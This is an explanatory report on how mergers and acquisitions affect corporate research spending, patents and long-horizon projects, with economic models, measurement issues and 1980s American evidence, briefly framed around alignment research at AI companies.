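# How mergers affect corporate research, and what this implies for AI alignment research

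## What is long-horizon research, and how is a merger's effect on it measured?

Companies pay for a large share of the world's research and carry out much of it in their own laboratories. When two companies merge, or one buys another, one management takes charge of both research programmes and may continue, combine, shrink or close them. Economists have studied these choices mainly through company accounts, patents and records of individual projects. Much of their evidence comes from the pharmaceutical industry, where outsiders can follow a drug project from one trial to the next. Historians have followed a smaller number of famous laboratories through changes of owner.

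The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and checking that they do. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the systems, so a merger between AI companies would put it under new management too.

### Kinds of research

The usual definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statistical offices follow when they count research and development (R&D). The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its manual sorts R&D into three types according to the expected use of the results:

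- Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of things, with no particular application in view.
- Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim.
- Experimental development draws on existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones, and produces some further knowledge on the way.

In computing, the manual's example of basic research is studying general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data. Studying how spammers work to find ways to reduce spam is applied research, and substantially improving an operating system is experimental development.

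Companies do little research out of pure curiosity. The basic research they do instead is what the manual calls "oriented". It has no specific use in view but has a direction, such as better energy saving, and whoever pays for it expects the knowledge to help with present or future problems. The manual calls basic research without that expectation "pure".

Long-horizon research is research whose results, if any, are expected to reach products only after many years. The manual has no type of that name, but it recommends classifying a project by asking how far ahead its results can be applied and how wide a range of fields they might apply to. Most basic research in companies is long-horizon by the first test, but applied research can be too. A drug maker that starts work on a poorly understood disease has a definite aim, so its research is applied, yet it may wait more than ten years for a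 medicine. Alignment research also spans the manual's types. A study of how neural networks represent concepts is oriented basic research, while a safety test for a model due out next month is closer to development.

According to the manual, essentially the same staff in the same unit sometimes do all three types of work. After a merger, a company with such a unit can move people from distant projects to near ones without closing anything. The manual also states that companies often go from basic to applied research by opening a new project to explore a promising result. If a new owner ends the basic programme, those later projects never open, so they will not appear on any list of cancelled projects.

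### Kinds of deal

In a merger, two companies become one. In an acquisition, one company, the buyer, purchases another, the target. The buyer may keep the target as a subsidiary or absorb it into its own departments. Economists commonly use "merger" for both.

A horizontal merger joins companies that compete, or would compete, in the same market. The European Commission's rules, as summarized on the EU's law website under the title *Guidelines on the assessment of horizontal mergers*, refer to "actual or potential competitors". Potential competitors matter for research because a start-up with a promising project and nothing on sale may be a potential competitor of the company that buys it. Other mergers join companies at different levels of a supply chain or in unrelated businesses. Economists call the second type diversifying or conglomerate mergers. Regulators spend most of their time on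 horizontal deals. Non-horizontal mergers made up less than 20% of the first-stage cases of the CMA, the British competition authority, in recent years, according to its *Merger Assessment Guidelines*. The Commission is revising its approach to both horizontal and non-horizontal mergers and asked for comments on a draft in 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU drafts stricter merger rules to tackle 'killer acquisitions' and market power*.

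A killer acquisition is a purchase made to stop the target's project and so prevent future competition. In a licence-and-hire deal, a company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Ownership does not change, so a researcher working from a list of mergers can easily miss the deal. *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2017) points out that the Thomson SDC database, a standard source on mergers, also lacks many smaller deals involving private firms.

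### What the measures capture

R&D spending is the obvious measure to start with, and listed companies publish it. But they only have to report it when the amount is "material", meaning large enough to matter to investors, so a blank in the accounts is hard to interpret. Lerner and Seru give the example of large investment banks, which often report no R&D even though they may employ dozens of people with doctorates in product development groups. *Mismeasuring Innovation Around the World*, a study of missing R&D and patent data, found that the gaps follow systematic patterns across companies and countries, and that excluding companies with missing data biases the results.

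The published R&D figure also covers the whole company, usually with no breakdown by product line or region. This is a serious problem after an acquisition, because the target's laboratory spending can no longer be separated from the buyer's. The total does not distinguish ten-year projects from ten-month ones either. Nor does high spending guarantee results. Between 2001 and 2011, Nokia spent more than three times as much on R&D as Apple but still struggled to bring out new products that people wanted.

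Research totals can also fall because the merged company has sold something. Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala tracked individual plants in *Postmerger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm* and found that buyers sold 27% of the plants they acquired, and closed 19%, within three years. The study covered plants in general, but if a research group leaves with a sold plant, the buyer's accounts will show a cut even though the work continues under another owner.

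Many studies use research intensity, which is R&D spending divided by sales. It allows comparison between companies of different sizes, but a merger can change it even when research spending stays the same. For example, if a buyer with sales of 100 and research spending of 10 acquires a target with sales of 50 and research spending of 2, the buyer's research intensity falls from 10% to 8%.

| | Sales | Research | Intensity |
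|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer before the merger | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Target before the merger | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Merged company, nothing cut | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Merged company after a 5% price rise, same quantities sold | 157.5 | 12 | 7.6% |
| Merged company after selling a business with sales of 50 and cutting research by 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The buyer's intensity drops from 10% to 8% after the merger, though no jobs or budgets have been cut. A price rise lowers it further. The last row is more misleading, since the merged company has cut its research spending by a sixth, yet its intensity has gone up. Adding the two companies' figures together for the years before the merger corrects the first error, because it shows that their combined intensity was already 8%. It doesn't correct the other two, so it is safer to look at the amount spent as well as the intensity.

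Patents come closer to measuring what research produces. They list the technology, the place and the inventors' names, so a researcher can track the target company's inventors after the merger. The number of patents is a proxy for the scale of the output, and citations in later patents are one for a patent's importance or novelty. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) uses both measures.

Timing is the main difficulty. Patent offices take years to grant a patent, and later inventors take more years to cite it. Lerner and Seru examined a widely used American database that ends in 2006. Counted by year of application, its patents peak in 2001 and then fall steeply. Applications actually kept rising, but the missing ones were still awaiting a decision. Patents from 1992 to 2006 had on average a third as many citations as patents from 1975 to 1991, largely because they had had less time to collect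 them. It can take a decade or more after filing to judge a patent's influence. Unless it corrects for these delays, a study of mergers from the last few years of a database is therefore likely to find a decline in innovation whether or not there was one.

The corrections are imperfect. One is to divide a patent's citations by the average for patents of the same year and technology. This also accounts for computer and electronics patents collecting more citations, and sooner, than chemical or mechanical ones. Another is to project the eventual total from the early citations. Lerner and Seru cite evidence that fundamental patents gather citations for much longer than routine ones, so this projection could undervalue long-horizon research that took the longest to matter.

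Lerner and Seru also checked the 2006 database against records that ran to 2012. The usual corrections removed only part of the error, and the remaining error varied with a company's market value, cash holdings and research intensity. The published version, Lerner and Seru (2022), also reports in its abstract that the biases remain after adjustment. Buyers and targets tend to differ from other companies in these respects, so merger studies can mistake an error in the data for an effect of the deal. Mergers also make it harder to establish who owns a patent. The 2006 database still matched subsidiaries to parents using a 1989 directory, so a company that had since bought or sold a subsidiary could be credited with too many or too few patents.

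Basic research may not lead to a patent. According to the OECD manual, its results usually appear in scientific journals or circulate among interested colleagues, whereas companies protect applied results through patents or secrecy. Counting scientific papers captures some of the research that a patent count misses, and papers list their authors and the authors' employers. But a company can stop publishing without stopping research, so the count would fall if a new owner imposed secrecy, just as it would if the new owner dismissed the scientists.

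The remaining approach is to follow individual projects and record which ones the merged company continues. This answers the question most directly, and it works well for drugs because clinical trials leave public records. The results still need careful interpretation, since a company may stop a project because the drug failed, or because the buyer and the target were developing nearly the same thing and one version was better. The records also begin only after the basic research is over. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* looks at whether drugs, and novel drugs in particular, reach the market, because most earlier work used outcomes that do not directly affect patients. Launches matter more to patients than patents do, but they happen many years after the decisions that made them possible.

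### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Companies do not merge at random, so even a perfect measure of research would not be enough to isolate a merger's effect. *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*, by Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson, examined 383 firms from 1988 to 2001. Large firms merged in response to expiring patents, which would soon leave them with excess capacity, and to gaps in their pipelines of new drugs. Small firms merged mainly to escape financial trouble.

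Firms in either position might well have cut research without merging. Suppose a drug maker spends 100 a year on research and would have cut that to 85 after losing a patent, but it merges and spends 80 instead. Comparing spending before and after the merger suggests a cut of 20, but the merger caused only 5 of that. The 85 is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same company without the merger, and nobody can observe it. For a small firm close to bankruptcy, the counterfactual may be no research at all, in which case even a severe cut by the buyer leaves more research than there would have been.

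Seru describes two kinds of target that can distort the measurement in opposite directions. Some buyers look for companies that are about to have good ideas. Research at these companies would have improved under any owner, so the merger looks better for research than it was. Other buyers choose a company that has already developed its one big idea. Its research would probably have become less remarkable anyway, so the merger looks worse than it was.

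### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual

In a **matched comparison**, the researcher pairs each merging company with one that did not merge but looked similar beforehand in size, industry, past research spending and, for drug makers, the age of its patents. When there are many characteristics to match, researchers often combine them into one number, the estimated probability that a company with those characteristics would merge (the "propensity score"), and choose the non-merging company with the nearest score. The estimated effect of the merger is the difference in research between the paired companies afterwards.

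Matching assumes that nothing beyond the recorded characteristics influences both the decision to merge and later research. This is a strong assumption, because managers know that a drug is disappointing in the laboratory well before any database shows it, and that knowledge may lead them to seek a merger. Matching also assumes that the merger doesn't affect the comparison company. In an industry with a few large firms, however, the best match is often a direct rival, which may expand or cut its own research in response.

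**Difference-in-differences.** Here the researcher compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (merging companies after − merging companies before) − (comparison companies after − comparison companies before)

The comparison removes any constant difference between the groups, such as the merging companies always having spent more. It assumes that without the merger, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before the deal. This check is useful but doesn't prove the assumption, because a patent that expires after the deal could change later spending without affecting the earlier trend. If managers start freezing projects during merger talks, the "before" figure is already too low, and the study will understate the cut.

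"The same amount" could also mean the same amount of money or the same proportion. Suppose research spending falls from 12 to 9 at the merging companies and from 8 to 6 at the comparison companies. The merging companies cut one unit more, which suggests the merger reduced research. But both groups cut a quarter of their spending, so by that measure the merger had no effect. The researcher has to decide whether the two groups would have changed by equal amounts or equal proportions without the merger, and the data from before the merger may not show which is right. Many studies combine this method with matching, which makes the groups' starting points more alike, so the choice matters less.

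**Abandoned mergers.** The third design uses difference-in-differences to compare companies that merged with companies whose mergers were announced and then abandoned. The second group had also attracted a buyer and agreed to a sale, so they share many of the unobserved features that matching cannot account for.

This design works only if the deals collapsed for reasons unrelated to the target's research or its prospects. If buyers walk away after seeing poor trial results, the failed group will contain more weak research, and the completed mergers will look better than they were. Deals that regulators block because the two companies' projects overlap are also unsuitable, since the cause is again related to the research. Seru, who used this design to study friendly takeovers, read the news coverage of each failed deal and kept only those that failed for unrelated reasons, such as deals from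 around the 1987 stock market crash. This selection depends on the researcher's reading of press reports and leaves fewer cases to study.

The failure must also not affect the target's research. A company whose sale has just fallen through may come under pressure from shareholders to show results, or lose scientists who had expected to leave. If its research improves under the pressure, the completed mergers will look harmful by comparison. Researchers can test for this by splitting the completed deals by type. Pressure on the failed targets should make every type of completed merger look worse, so a decline that appears in only one type is more likely to come from the mergers themselves.

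## Why would a merged company do less research, or more?

A company usually pays for a research project if it expects the project to earn more than it costs. A merger can change this calculation even when the scientists, equipment and idea stay the same, because the new owner also owns other things that the project could help or harm. Some economic models of these effects predict cuts in research and others predict increases, and one can usually find the assumption responsible for the difference.

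### The replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a company in a competitive industry. *Horizontal Mergers and Innovation* (Jullien and Lefouili, 2018) explains that the incentive to do research depends on how much the innovation would add to profits. A monopolist already earns good profits, and a new product would partly replace them. Economists call this the replacement effect.

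Suppose a company earns 60 from an old drug and would earn 100 in total if it also had a better one, a gain of 40. A newcomer with no existing drug could earn 70 from the better drug. If the research costs 50, the newcomer will do it and the established company won't. If the established company buys the newcomer before the research starts, the project is no longer worth doing, because its new owner would gain only 40 from it. An acquisition made in order to stop such a project is called a killer acquisition.

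Arrow's conclusion holds only if nobody threatens to enter the monopolist's market. Suppose instead that the newcomer will launch the drug unless the established company does so first, and that competition would cut the established company's profit from 60 to 10. The established company then earns 100 if it develops the drug first and 10 if it doesn't. Its gain of 90 is larger than the newcomer's 70, so it has the stronger reason to do the research. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. But buying the newcomer removes the threat, so the established company's gain falls back to 40 unless a third company is working on a similar drug.

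Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that size and market power can promote innovation. The economist Carl Shapiro sees no fundamental conflict between this view and Arrow's. On his reading, strong competition before an innovation encourages research because companies have little existing profit to lose, while strong competition afterwards discourages it because the innovator earns less. A merger can weaken competition at both stages. It also puts two research programmes under one management, an effect that neither Schumpeter nor Arrow analysed.

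### Two labs under one owner

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are each trying to develop a product for a new market, and neither has existing profits to protect. Each lab has a 50% chance of success, independent of the other's result. If only one lab succeeds, its owner earns 100. If both succeed under separate owners, they compete and earn 30 each. If both succeed under one owner, that owner avoids the competition and earns 110 in total.

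| Outcome | Chance | Separate owner of Lab B | Merged owner running both labs | Merged owner running only Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs would succeed | 25% | 30 | 110 | 100 |
| Only Lab A would succeed | 25% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Only Lab B would succeed | 25% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Neither would succeed | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average earnings | | 32.5 | 77.5 | 50 |

Lab B is worth 32.5 to a separate owner but only 27.5 (77.5 minus 50) to the merged owner. If it costs 30 to run, a separate owner will keep it open and the merged owner will close it.

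The difference comes entirely from the case in which both labs succeed. A separate owner of Lab B would then earn 30, partly by taking customers from Lab A's product. The merged owner gains only 10 from the second product, because it would have earned 100 from Lab A's product anyway. *Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for two companies that merge into a monopoly without saving any costs. The merged company puts less effort into research if the extra profit from a second success is smaller than what each rival would have earned when both succeeded, and more if it is larger.

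*A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) uses assumptions under which the merged company always does less research. Several companies try to discover the same product, and each can raise its chance of success by spending more. A sole discoverer wins the whole prize, two discoverers get a small share each, and three or more get nothing. Because the products are identical, a second success in the merged company's labs adds nothing to its profit. A separate company would have earned a small share from that success, so the merged company reduces its effort in both labs.

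The companies outside the merger respond by raising their own research effort, and total effort falls only if the number of companies in the industry is below a threshold. That threshold depends on the costs of research. In one numerical version of the model it was 30 companies, so most real industries could fall below it.

In the model, fiercer competition does not always mean that a merger cuts research more. Jullien and Lefouili point out that if competition between two successful companies destroys all their profits, the merger has no effect on research effort, because a second success is then worth nothing to a separate owner either.

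D'Annunzio and colleagues allow the products to differ, which can reverse the prediction. In the two-lab example, if competition leaves each successful rival with 5 instead of 30, Lab B is worth 26.25 to a separate owner and still 27.5 to the merged owner, who can set both prices together. At a cost of 27, only the merged owner would run it. In the market that D'Annunzio and colleagues analyze in detail, the merger increases research when the products are close substitutes and reduces it when they are more distinct. Consumers seldom benefit from the increase, because they also pay more. In the simulations, they gained from a merger to monopoly only within a small range of conditions, and they always lost when a third company remained in the market.

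The third company has its own reason to do more research. If it succeeds, it will compete with a merged rival that charges higher prices, so success is worth more than it was before the merger. In this model, the third company never cuts research when the merging companies do, so a study that uses it as the matched comparison will tend to overstate their cut.

*Horizontal mergers and product innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2018) extended the analysis to companies that already have products to improve, as most do. After a merger, setting prices together made innovation more profitable, but taking account of the sales it took from the partner made it less so. The second effect was larger in the paper's simulations, so research fell. Jullien and Lefouili object that the simulations covered only a few of the ways customers might respond to price and quality, so the result could differ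 in other cases.

The argument has influenced regulators. The European Commission, where Federico and Langus worked, approved the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017 on conditions meant to protect innovation. In earlier cases it had worried about specific products close to completion. This time, according to Jullien and Lefouili, it also considered the companies' overall research spending, including spending on research they had not yet begun.

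### Duplicated research

In Federico and colleagues' 2017 model, the merged company divides its research budget equally between its labs. *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* (Denicolò and Polo, 2018) showed that an equal split is sometimes a mistake, and that a company that avoids this mistake may innovate more after merging.

Suppose a company has two units of money to spend, and one unit gives a lab a 30% chance of success. If the company gives one unit to each of two labs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% rather than 60%, because 9% of the time both succeed and the second discovery of the same product is wasted. Putting both units into one lab is better if the second unit raises that lab's chance to 60%. If the extra money is less productive and raises it only to 45%, the company should keep both labs.

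The exact condition for an equal split is that the probability of failure is "log-convex" in spending, meaning that each extra unit of money removes a smaller fraction of the remaining chance of failure than the unit before. Returns must diminish quickly for this to hold, so diminishing returns alone are not enough.

Denicolò and Polo work through a case in which the chance of success is the square root of spending, so that spending 1 guarantees success. Their formulas give these results for a small prize and a large one:

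| | Spending before the merger | Chance of innovation before | Spending after the merger | Chance of innovation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize worth 1 | 0.16 in each lab | 64% | 0.11 in each lab | 56% |
| Prize worth 3 | 0.73 in each lab | 98% | 1 in one lab, 0 in the other | 100% |

With the small prize, the merger reduces both spending and the chance of innovation, as in Federico and colleagues' model. With the large prize, the merged company closes a lab and cuts total spending by about a third, yet the innovation becomes slightly more likely. In that case, the merger would look harmful to research if we measured only budgets or the number of labs.

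No real lab can guarantee success by spending more, so closing one lab is riskier in practice than in this example. The argument also applies only when both labs are looking for the same thing. Denicolò and Polo add that mergers are more likely to help when the two projects tend to succeed or fail together. When nobody knows which approach to a difficult problem will work, a second lab with a different approach may succeed if the first fails, so closing it does more harm. Other theorists, including Igor Letina and Richard Gilbert, have shown that mergers can reduce the variety of projects that companies pursue.

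Both sides of this debate had some connection to merger policy. Federico and Langus worked for a regulator. The consultancy Compass Lexecon and the law firm Baker McKenzie sponsored the project behind Denicolò and Polo's paper and supported Jullien and Lefouili's. But anyone can check the algebra, and the two sides disagree about which assumptions fit actual companies.

### Cheaper production and better products

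The effect of a merger also depends on what the research is for. *Mergers and Demand-Enhancing Innovation* (Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili, 2024) compares research that lowers production costs with research that attracts more customers, in a model where both companies already sell products.

Cost-reducing research is the simpler case. If a new process saves 1 per unit and a company makes 1,000 units, the process is worth 1,000. A merger that raises prices also reduces sales. If the company now makes only 800 units, the same process is worth 800, so research costing 900 no longer pays. Bourreau and colleagues found that a merger always reduces this kind of research in their model, unless the merger brings other savings or the companies learn from each other's work.

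A merger can make research that improves a product more or less profitable. Suppose an improvement brings in 100 customers and the company makes 10 on each, for a total of 1,000. After a merger, it makes 15 on each customer because prices are higher, but some of the 100 now switch from the other product it owns. If 20 of them do, the company gains 80 customers overall and the improvement is worth 1,200, but if 50 do, it gains only 50 and the improvement is worth 750.

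Bourreau and colleagues express this by comparing two ratios. The innovation diversion ratio is the share of customers won through innovation who come from the merger partner. The price diversion ratio is the share of customers lost through a price rise who go to the partner. A high price diversion ratio means the merger raises profit margins a lot, which makes each new customer more valuable. If production savings exactly cancel the merger's direct effect on prices, research falls when the innovation diversion ratio is higher than the price diversion ratio and rises when it is lower.

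Under several standard models of customer demand, mergers that brought no savings or shared knowledge reduced research in many cases but not all. *The Effect of Horizontal Mergers, When Firms Compete in Prices and Investments* (Motta and Tarantino, 2018) reached a more pessimistic result, that total investment rises only if the merger makes the companies sufficiently more efficient.

The newest general model helps explain why such results differ. Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026), in *Mergers and R&D Investment*, note that much earlier work assumed either that a company earns nothing if its research fails or that research always succeeds. Without these assumptions, a merger's effect can depend on how much research the companies were doing beforehand. In some markets a merger increases research only if they were doing little, and in others only if they were doing a lot.

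They also identify one case with a clear answer. Research falls if the merger can't affect prices, for instance because a government regulates them, as happens with some medicines. The merged company still considers the sales that each lab's success would take from the other product, but it doesn't gain higher margins. This again assumes that combining brings no other gains.

### Shared knowledge and equipment

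Research often produces spillovers, which are benefits to others who did not pay for it. Competitors read a company's patents and papers, hire its former staff and learn from its failures. A company ignores the benefit to its rivals when it sets its research budget. If it merges with one of them, the benefit to that rival stays inside the merged company and becomes a reason to do more research.

In the original two-lab example, suppose that Lab B's work also gives Lab A knowledge worth 6. A separate owner of Lab B still values it at 32.5, because the 6 goes to a competitor. The merged owner now values Lab B at 27.5 plus 6, or 33.5, which is more than its cost of 30, so it keeps the lab open. If Lab A's work also gives Lab B knowledge worth 6, Lab B's value rises by the same amount for either owner, so the merged owner still values it more.

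Bourreau and colleagues show that spillovers can make a merger increase research when it would otherwise have reduced it. They also cite the economist Michael Salinger's rule that, in markets without price competition, a merger reduces research only if the share of new sales taken from the partner exceeds the share of the research benefit that passes to the partner.

Shared equipment works in a similar way. The merged owner in the example would pay up to 27.5 for Lab B, so it would keep the lab if shared instruments or computers cut the cost by about 8%, from 30 to 27.5. Moraga-González and Motchenkova find that sharing knowledge while the research is under way makes an increase in research more likely in all their cases. Sharing the finished innovation sometimes makes an increase less likely, because once one division has succeeded, the other can use the result and has less need to succeed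 itself.

These forces balance differently in long-horizon research, which often has a low chance of success. If each lab in the example has a 10% chance instead of 50%, Lab B is worth 9.3 to a separate owner and 9.1 to a merged one. The gap shrinks from 15% to about 2%, because both labs would succeed only 1% of the time. Knowledge worth as little as 0.3 to Lab A would make the merged owner value Lab B more than a separate owner would. So if two companies are pursuing the same long shot, rivalry between their future products gives them little reason to cut it after merging.

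The replacement effect does not fade in this way. If the better drug in the earlier example has only a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth 4 to the established company and 7 to the newcomer. The established company's incentive is still lower by the same proportion, so a buyer with an old product to protect may drop even a very uncertain project.

### Debt, savings targets and the hope of being bought

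In the models so far, a company funds every project that is worth more than it costs. Real companies can run short of cash, and a buyer often borrows to pay for an acquisition. If it borrows 1,000 at 6% interest, it owes 60 a year in interest whether or not its products sell. Missing an interest payment can lead to bankruptcy, while postponing a research project has no immediate penalty. Managers may therefore cut research even when they believe it is worth more than it costs.

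Savings targets create a similar pressure. Buyers often justify the price of an acquisition by promising shareholders a set amount of annual savings within a few years. Closing a laboratory that costs 20 a year contributes 20 towards the target. If the laboratory would have produced its first product in ten years, the loss appears long after the deadline. Projects close to launch are safer, because cancelling them would reduce sales while shareholders are still watching. But managers could also meet the target without cutting research, by combining sales offices or factories.

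The prospect of a merger can also encourage research. Suppose a start-up can spend 30 on a project with a 50% chance of success. If it had to sell the product itself, it would earn 50, so its expected revenue is 25 and it won't start the project. A large company with an established sales force could earn 90 from the same product. If the two would agree on a purchase price of 70 once the project succeeds, the start-up's expected revenue rises to 35 and it goes ahead.

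Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov developed this argument in 2013. In their model, small companies may do more research when they can sell themselves to larger ones, while large companies may prefer buying innovations to competing with small rivals to develop them. Studies that compare research before and after a deal can easily miss the extra research by small companies, because it happens before the deal and some of it is done by start-ups that hoped for a buyer but never found one.

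### When theory predicts cuts

Economists disagree about what to presume when they know little about a particular merger, and Jullien and Lefouili contrast two positions. Michael Katz and Howard Shelanski proposed in 2007 that regulators start by assuming a merger has no effect on innovation, unless it creates a monopoly. Shapiro argued in 2012 that regulators know enough to presume harm to competition in innovation when the only two companies pursuing a particular line of research merge, unless the companies can show offsetting benefits.

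The models do suggest several things that an outsider could look for. A cut is more likely when:

- the two companies are developing products for the same use and few others are, which trial registers or patents may show;
- the buyer already sells a product that the target's project would displace, and no third company is close to launching a replacement;
- in similar markets, two competing products both earn good profits, but a company that owns both earns little more than it would from one;
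- the research is meant to lower production costs, and the merger is likely to raise prices and reduce output;
- regulators set the prices of the products;
- the companies rarely cite each other's patents and use different equipment, so they have little to gain from working together.

A merged company is also more likely to cut research if it has borrowed heavily or has to meet a large savings target soon. These cuts would probably fall on research that is far from producing results, even if the other company was doing nothing similar, whereas cuts caused mainly by rivalry between products would probably be concentrated in projects where the two companies overlap.

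## Do companies spend less on research after they merge?

Merged companies usually spend a smaller share of their sales on research than they did before. Estimates of the fall range from almost nothing to more than a third, and part of it comes from rising sales rather than cuts. Their total research spending often holds steady or rises. However, the acquired company's research budget tends to grow more slowly, and its inventors tend to produce fewer patents. So mergers typically reduce research at the acquired company, but their effect on research at the merged company as a whole is unclear.

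This roughly matches earlier reviews. *M&A and R&D* (Szücs, 2011) reports that most of them concluded that mergers have a weak negative relationship with research, although individual studies had found increases, decreases and no effect. *The Success Factors of Technology-Sourcing Through Mergers & Acquisitions* (Schön and Pyka, 2013), an "intuitive meta-analysis" of deals made to obtain technology, notes that researchers had long concentrated on the financial results of mergers. A single average for research would be hard to interpret because studies differ in whether they follow the buyer or the target, and in whether they measure research spending or patents.

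### American manufacturers in the 1970s and 1980s

Much of the early work came out of a political argument. American companies' own spending on research grew by almost 7% a year after inflation between 1979 and 1984, but by only about 2% a year over the next few years. Takeovers increased sharply at the same time. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds science, found that 24 of the country's 200 largest research spenders had merged or restructured between 1984 and 1986. Those 24 companies spent 5.3% less on research in 1987 than in 1986, while the others spent 5.4% more.

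In *The Effect of Takeover Activity on Corporate Research and Development* (1988), by contrast, the economist Bronwyn Hall found "very little evidence" that acquisitions reduced research. She studied about 300 acquisitions of listed manufacturers by other listed companies, adding together the buyer's and target's figures from before each deal. But her data ended in 1985, so they could show little about the decade's largest deals.

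Hall also objected to the NSF's comparison of amounts spent, because most of the restructured companies seemed to be shrinking and a smaller company would normally spend less on research. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the research stopped or continued under new owners. Also, only 16 of the 24 cases were acquisitions.

Hall (1989), in *The Impact of Corporate Restructuring on Industrial Research and Development*, extended the data to 1987, with about 2,500 manufacturers and 480 acquisitions. This time research intensity did fall slightly more at merged companies than at others, but the difference disappeared when she included only companies that reported research both before and after the deal. Most of the decline came from about 80 companies that had reported research and were then acquired by buyers that reported none. Some of these buyers may have closed the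 laboratories, while others may have kept them without having to report the cost.

Hall then looked only at companies that did research, and the size of the fall depended on what she compared them with:

| Companies used for comparison | Gap in the buyer's research intensity two years after an acquisition |
|---|---|
| Others in the same industry | 0.88 percentage points lower |
| Others with the same research intensity two years earlier | 0.58 points lower |
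| Others with the same research intensity one year earlier | 0.33 points lower |

The gap with the rest of the industry is the largest of the three figures, but some of it existed before the deals. During the 1980s, the companies making acquisitions were increasingly ones that did little research by their industry's standards. The smallest figure may be too low, because it compares spending with one year earlier, when the buyer already owned the target, and so misses any cuts the buyer made immediately. The middle figure is probably the most informative, although Hall warns that the calculations treat each year of a company's data as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

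For 1982 to 1987, she estimated an overall fall in research spending from 3.4% to 2.9% of sales, or about a seventh. She considered this economically large but statistically weak.

Hitt, Hoskisson and colleagues (1991), in *Effects of Acquisitions on R&D Inputs and Outputs*, found firmer evidence of a decline. They studied 191 acquisitions made between 1970 and 1986, using data from up to three years before and three years after each deal. They combined the buyer's and target's figures from before the deal, and subtracted the average research intensity of the companies' industries. The correlations in their paper imply that research intensity fell by an average of about half a percentage point relative to the industry, close to Hall's estimate. Spending rose slightly after the acquisitions, but fell relative to competitors' spending. The number of patents had been rising by an average of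 1.69 a year before the deals, and fell by 1.88 a year afterwards.

This study should have compared merging companies with similar companies that did not merge, but it compared them with an industry average. The difference probably matters, because *R&D Intensity and Acquisitions in High Technology Industries* (2000) found that electronics companies with low research intensity made more acquisitions. If such companies make acquisitions instead of doing their own research, their low spending is partly a reason for the merger rather than a result of it.

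### Debt and leveraged buyouts

Hall also tested whether borrowing explained the falls better than the acquisitions did. She found 177 cases in which a company's long-term debt rose in a single year by more than 75% of its total market value (shares plus debt). Not all of these companies had made an acquisition. Between 1982 and 1987, their research intensity fell from 3.4% to 2.6%, a larger drop than the one after acquisitions.

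Part of that drop again reflected differences that existed before the borrowing. In a separate analysis of all companies, not only the 177, Hall estimated that a debt increase of this size would reduce research intensity by 0.56 percentage points, or about 15% for a typical company that did research. The full effect took at least three years to appear, so studies that follow companies for only a year or two after a deal would miss some of it.

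Once Hall accounted for changes in debt, most of the apparent effect of acquisitions disappeared. Among companies that did research, the remaining fall was 0.18 points when she also allowed for their earlier research intensity. The margin of error was wide enough to include both no effect and a cut of nearly half a point. It was also hard to tell which acquisitions had caused the borrowing. Hall looked up a sample of the apparently debt-financed deals in the *Wall Street Journal*'s index and could confirm debt financing for only 12% of them.

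This explanation fits less well with what Hitt and colleagues found. When they controlled for each company's debt-to-equity ratio, acquisitions still predicted lower research intensity, but the ratio did not. However, Hall looked at sudden increases in debt rather than its level, and a company that has always carried a lot of debt may have planned its research budget around the payments.

Even if debt does reduce research, the lost projects may not have been worth doing. The economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with spare cash often spend it on poor projects, and that debt prevents this. Critics of takeovers replied that investors undervalue research because it takes so long to pay off, which makes companies with good laboratories cheap to buy. They argued that the new owners then cut valuable projects to pay the interest. Both arguments imply that research will fall after a heavily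 indebted takeover, so the fall is not enough to determine which is right.

Stock prices provide some indirect evidence. One study that Hall cites found that the shares of 62 companies rose by an average of 1.8% over 20 days after they announced increases in research spending. Investors who ignored the long term would not have reacted this way. But managers who expect investors to be impatient may announce only their most promising projects, so a price rise doesn't prove that investors value research correctly. In a later paper, *Corporate Restructuring and Investment Horizons* (1991), Hall concluded that companies were responding sensibly to debt becoming cheaper relative to equity, but she still doubted whether American takeovers led to the right amount of long-run investment.

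Heavy borrowing does not always lead to lasting research cuts. The chemical company DuPont borrowed heavily in 1981 to buy the oil company Conoco. It repaid the debt fairly quickly, and by 1985 the combined company's research spending had grown, both in dollars and as a share of sales.

In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors, often including the company's managers, buys a listed company mainly with borrowed money. The buyouts of the 1980s involved little research, so there was little to cut. Hall counted seven buyouts in the six manufacturing industries that spent more than 2% of sales on research, and 58 in the ten industries that spent less than 1%. The bought-out companies employed about 4% of manufacturing workers but did about 1% of the research. Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, one of the best-known buyout firms, told investors that it looked for steady cash flow and for products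 that did not face rapid technological change. Laboratories also make poor security for a loan, because a bank can resell an office building much more easily than the knowledge of a research team.

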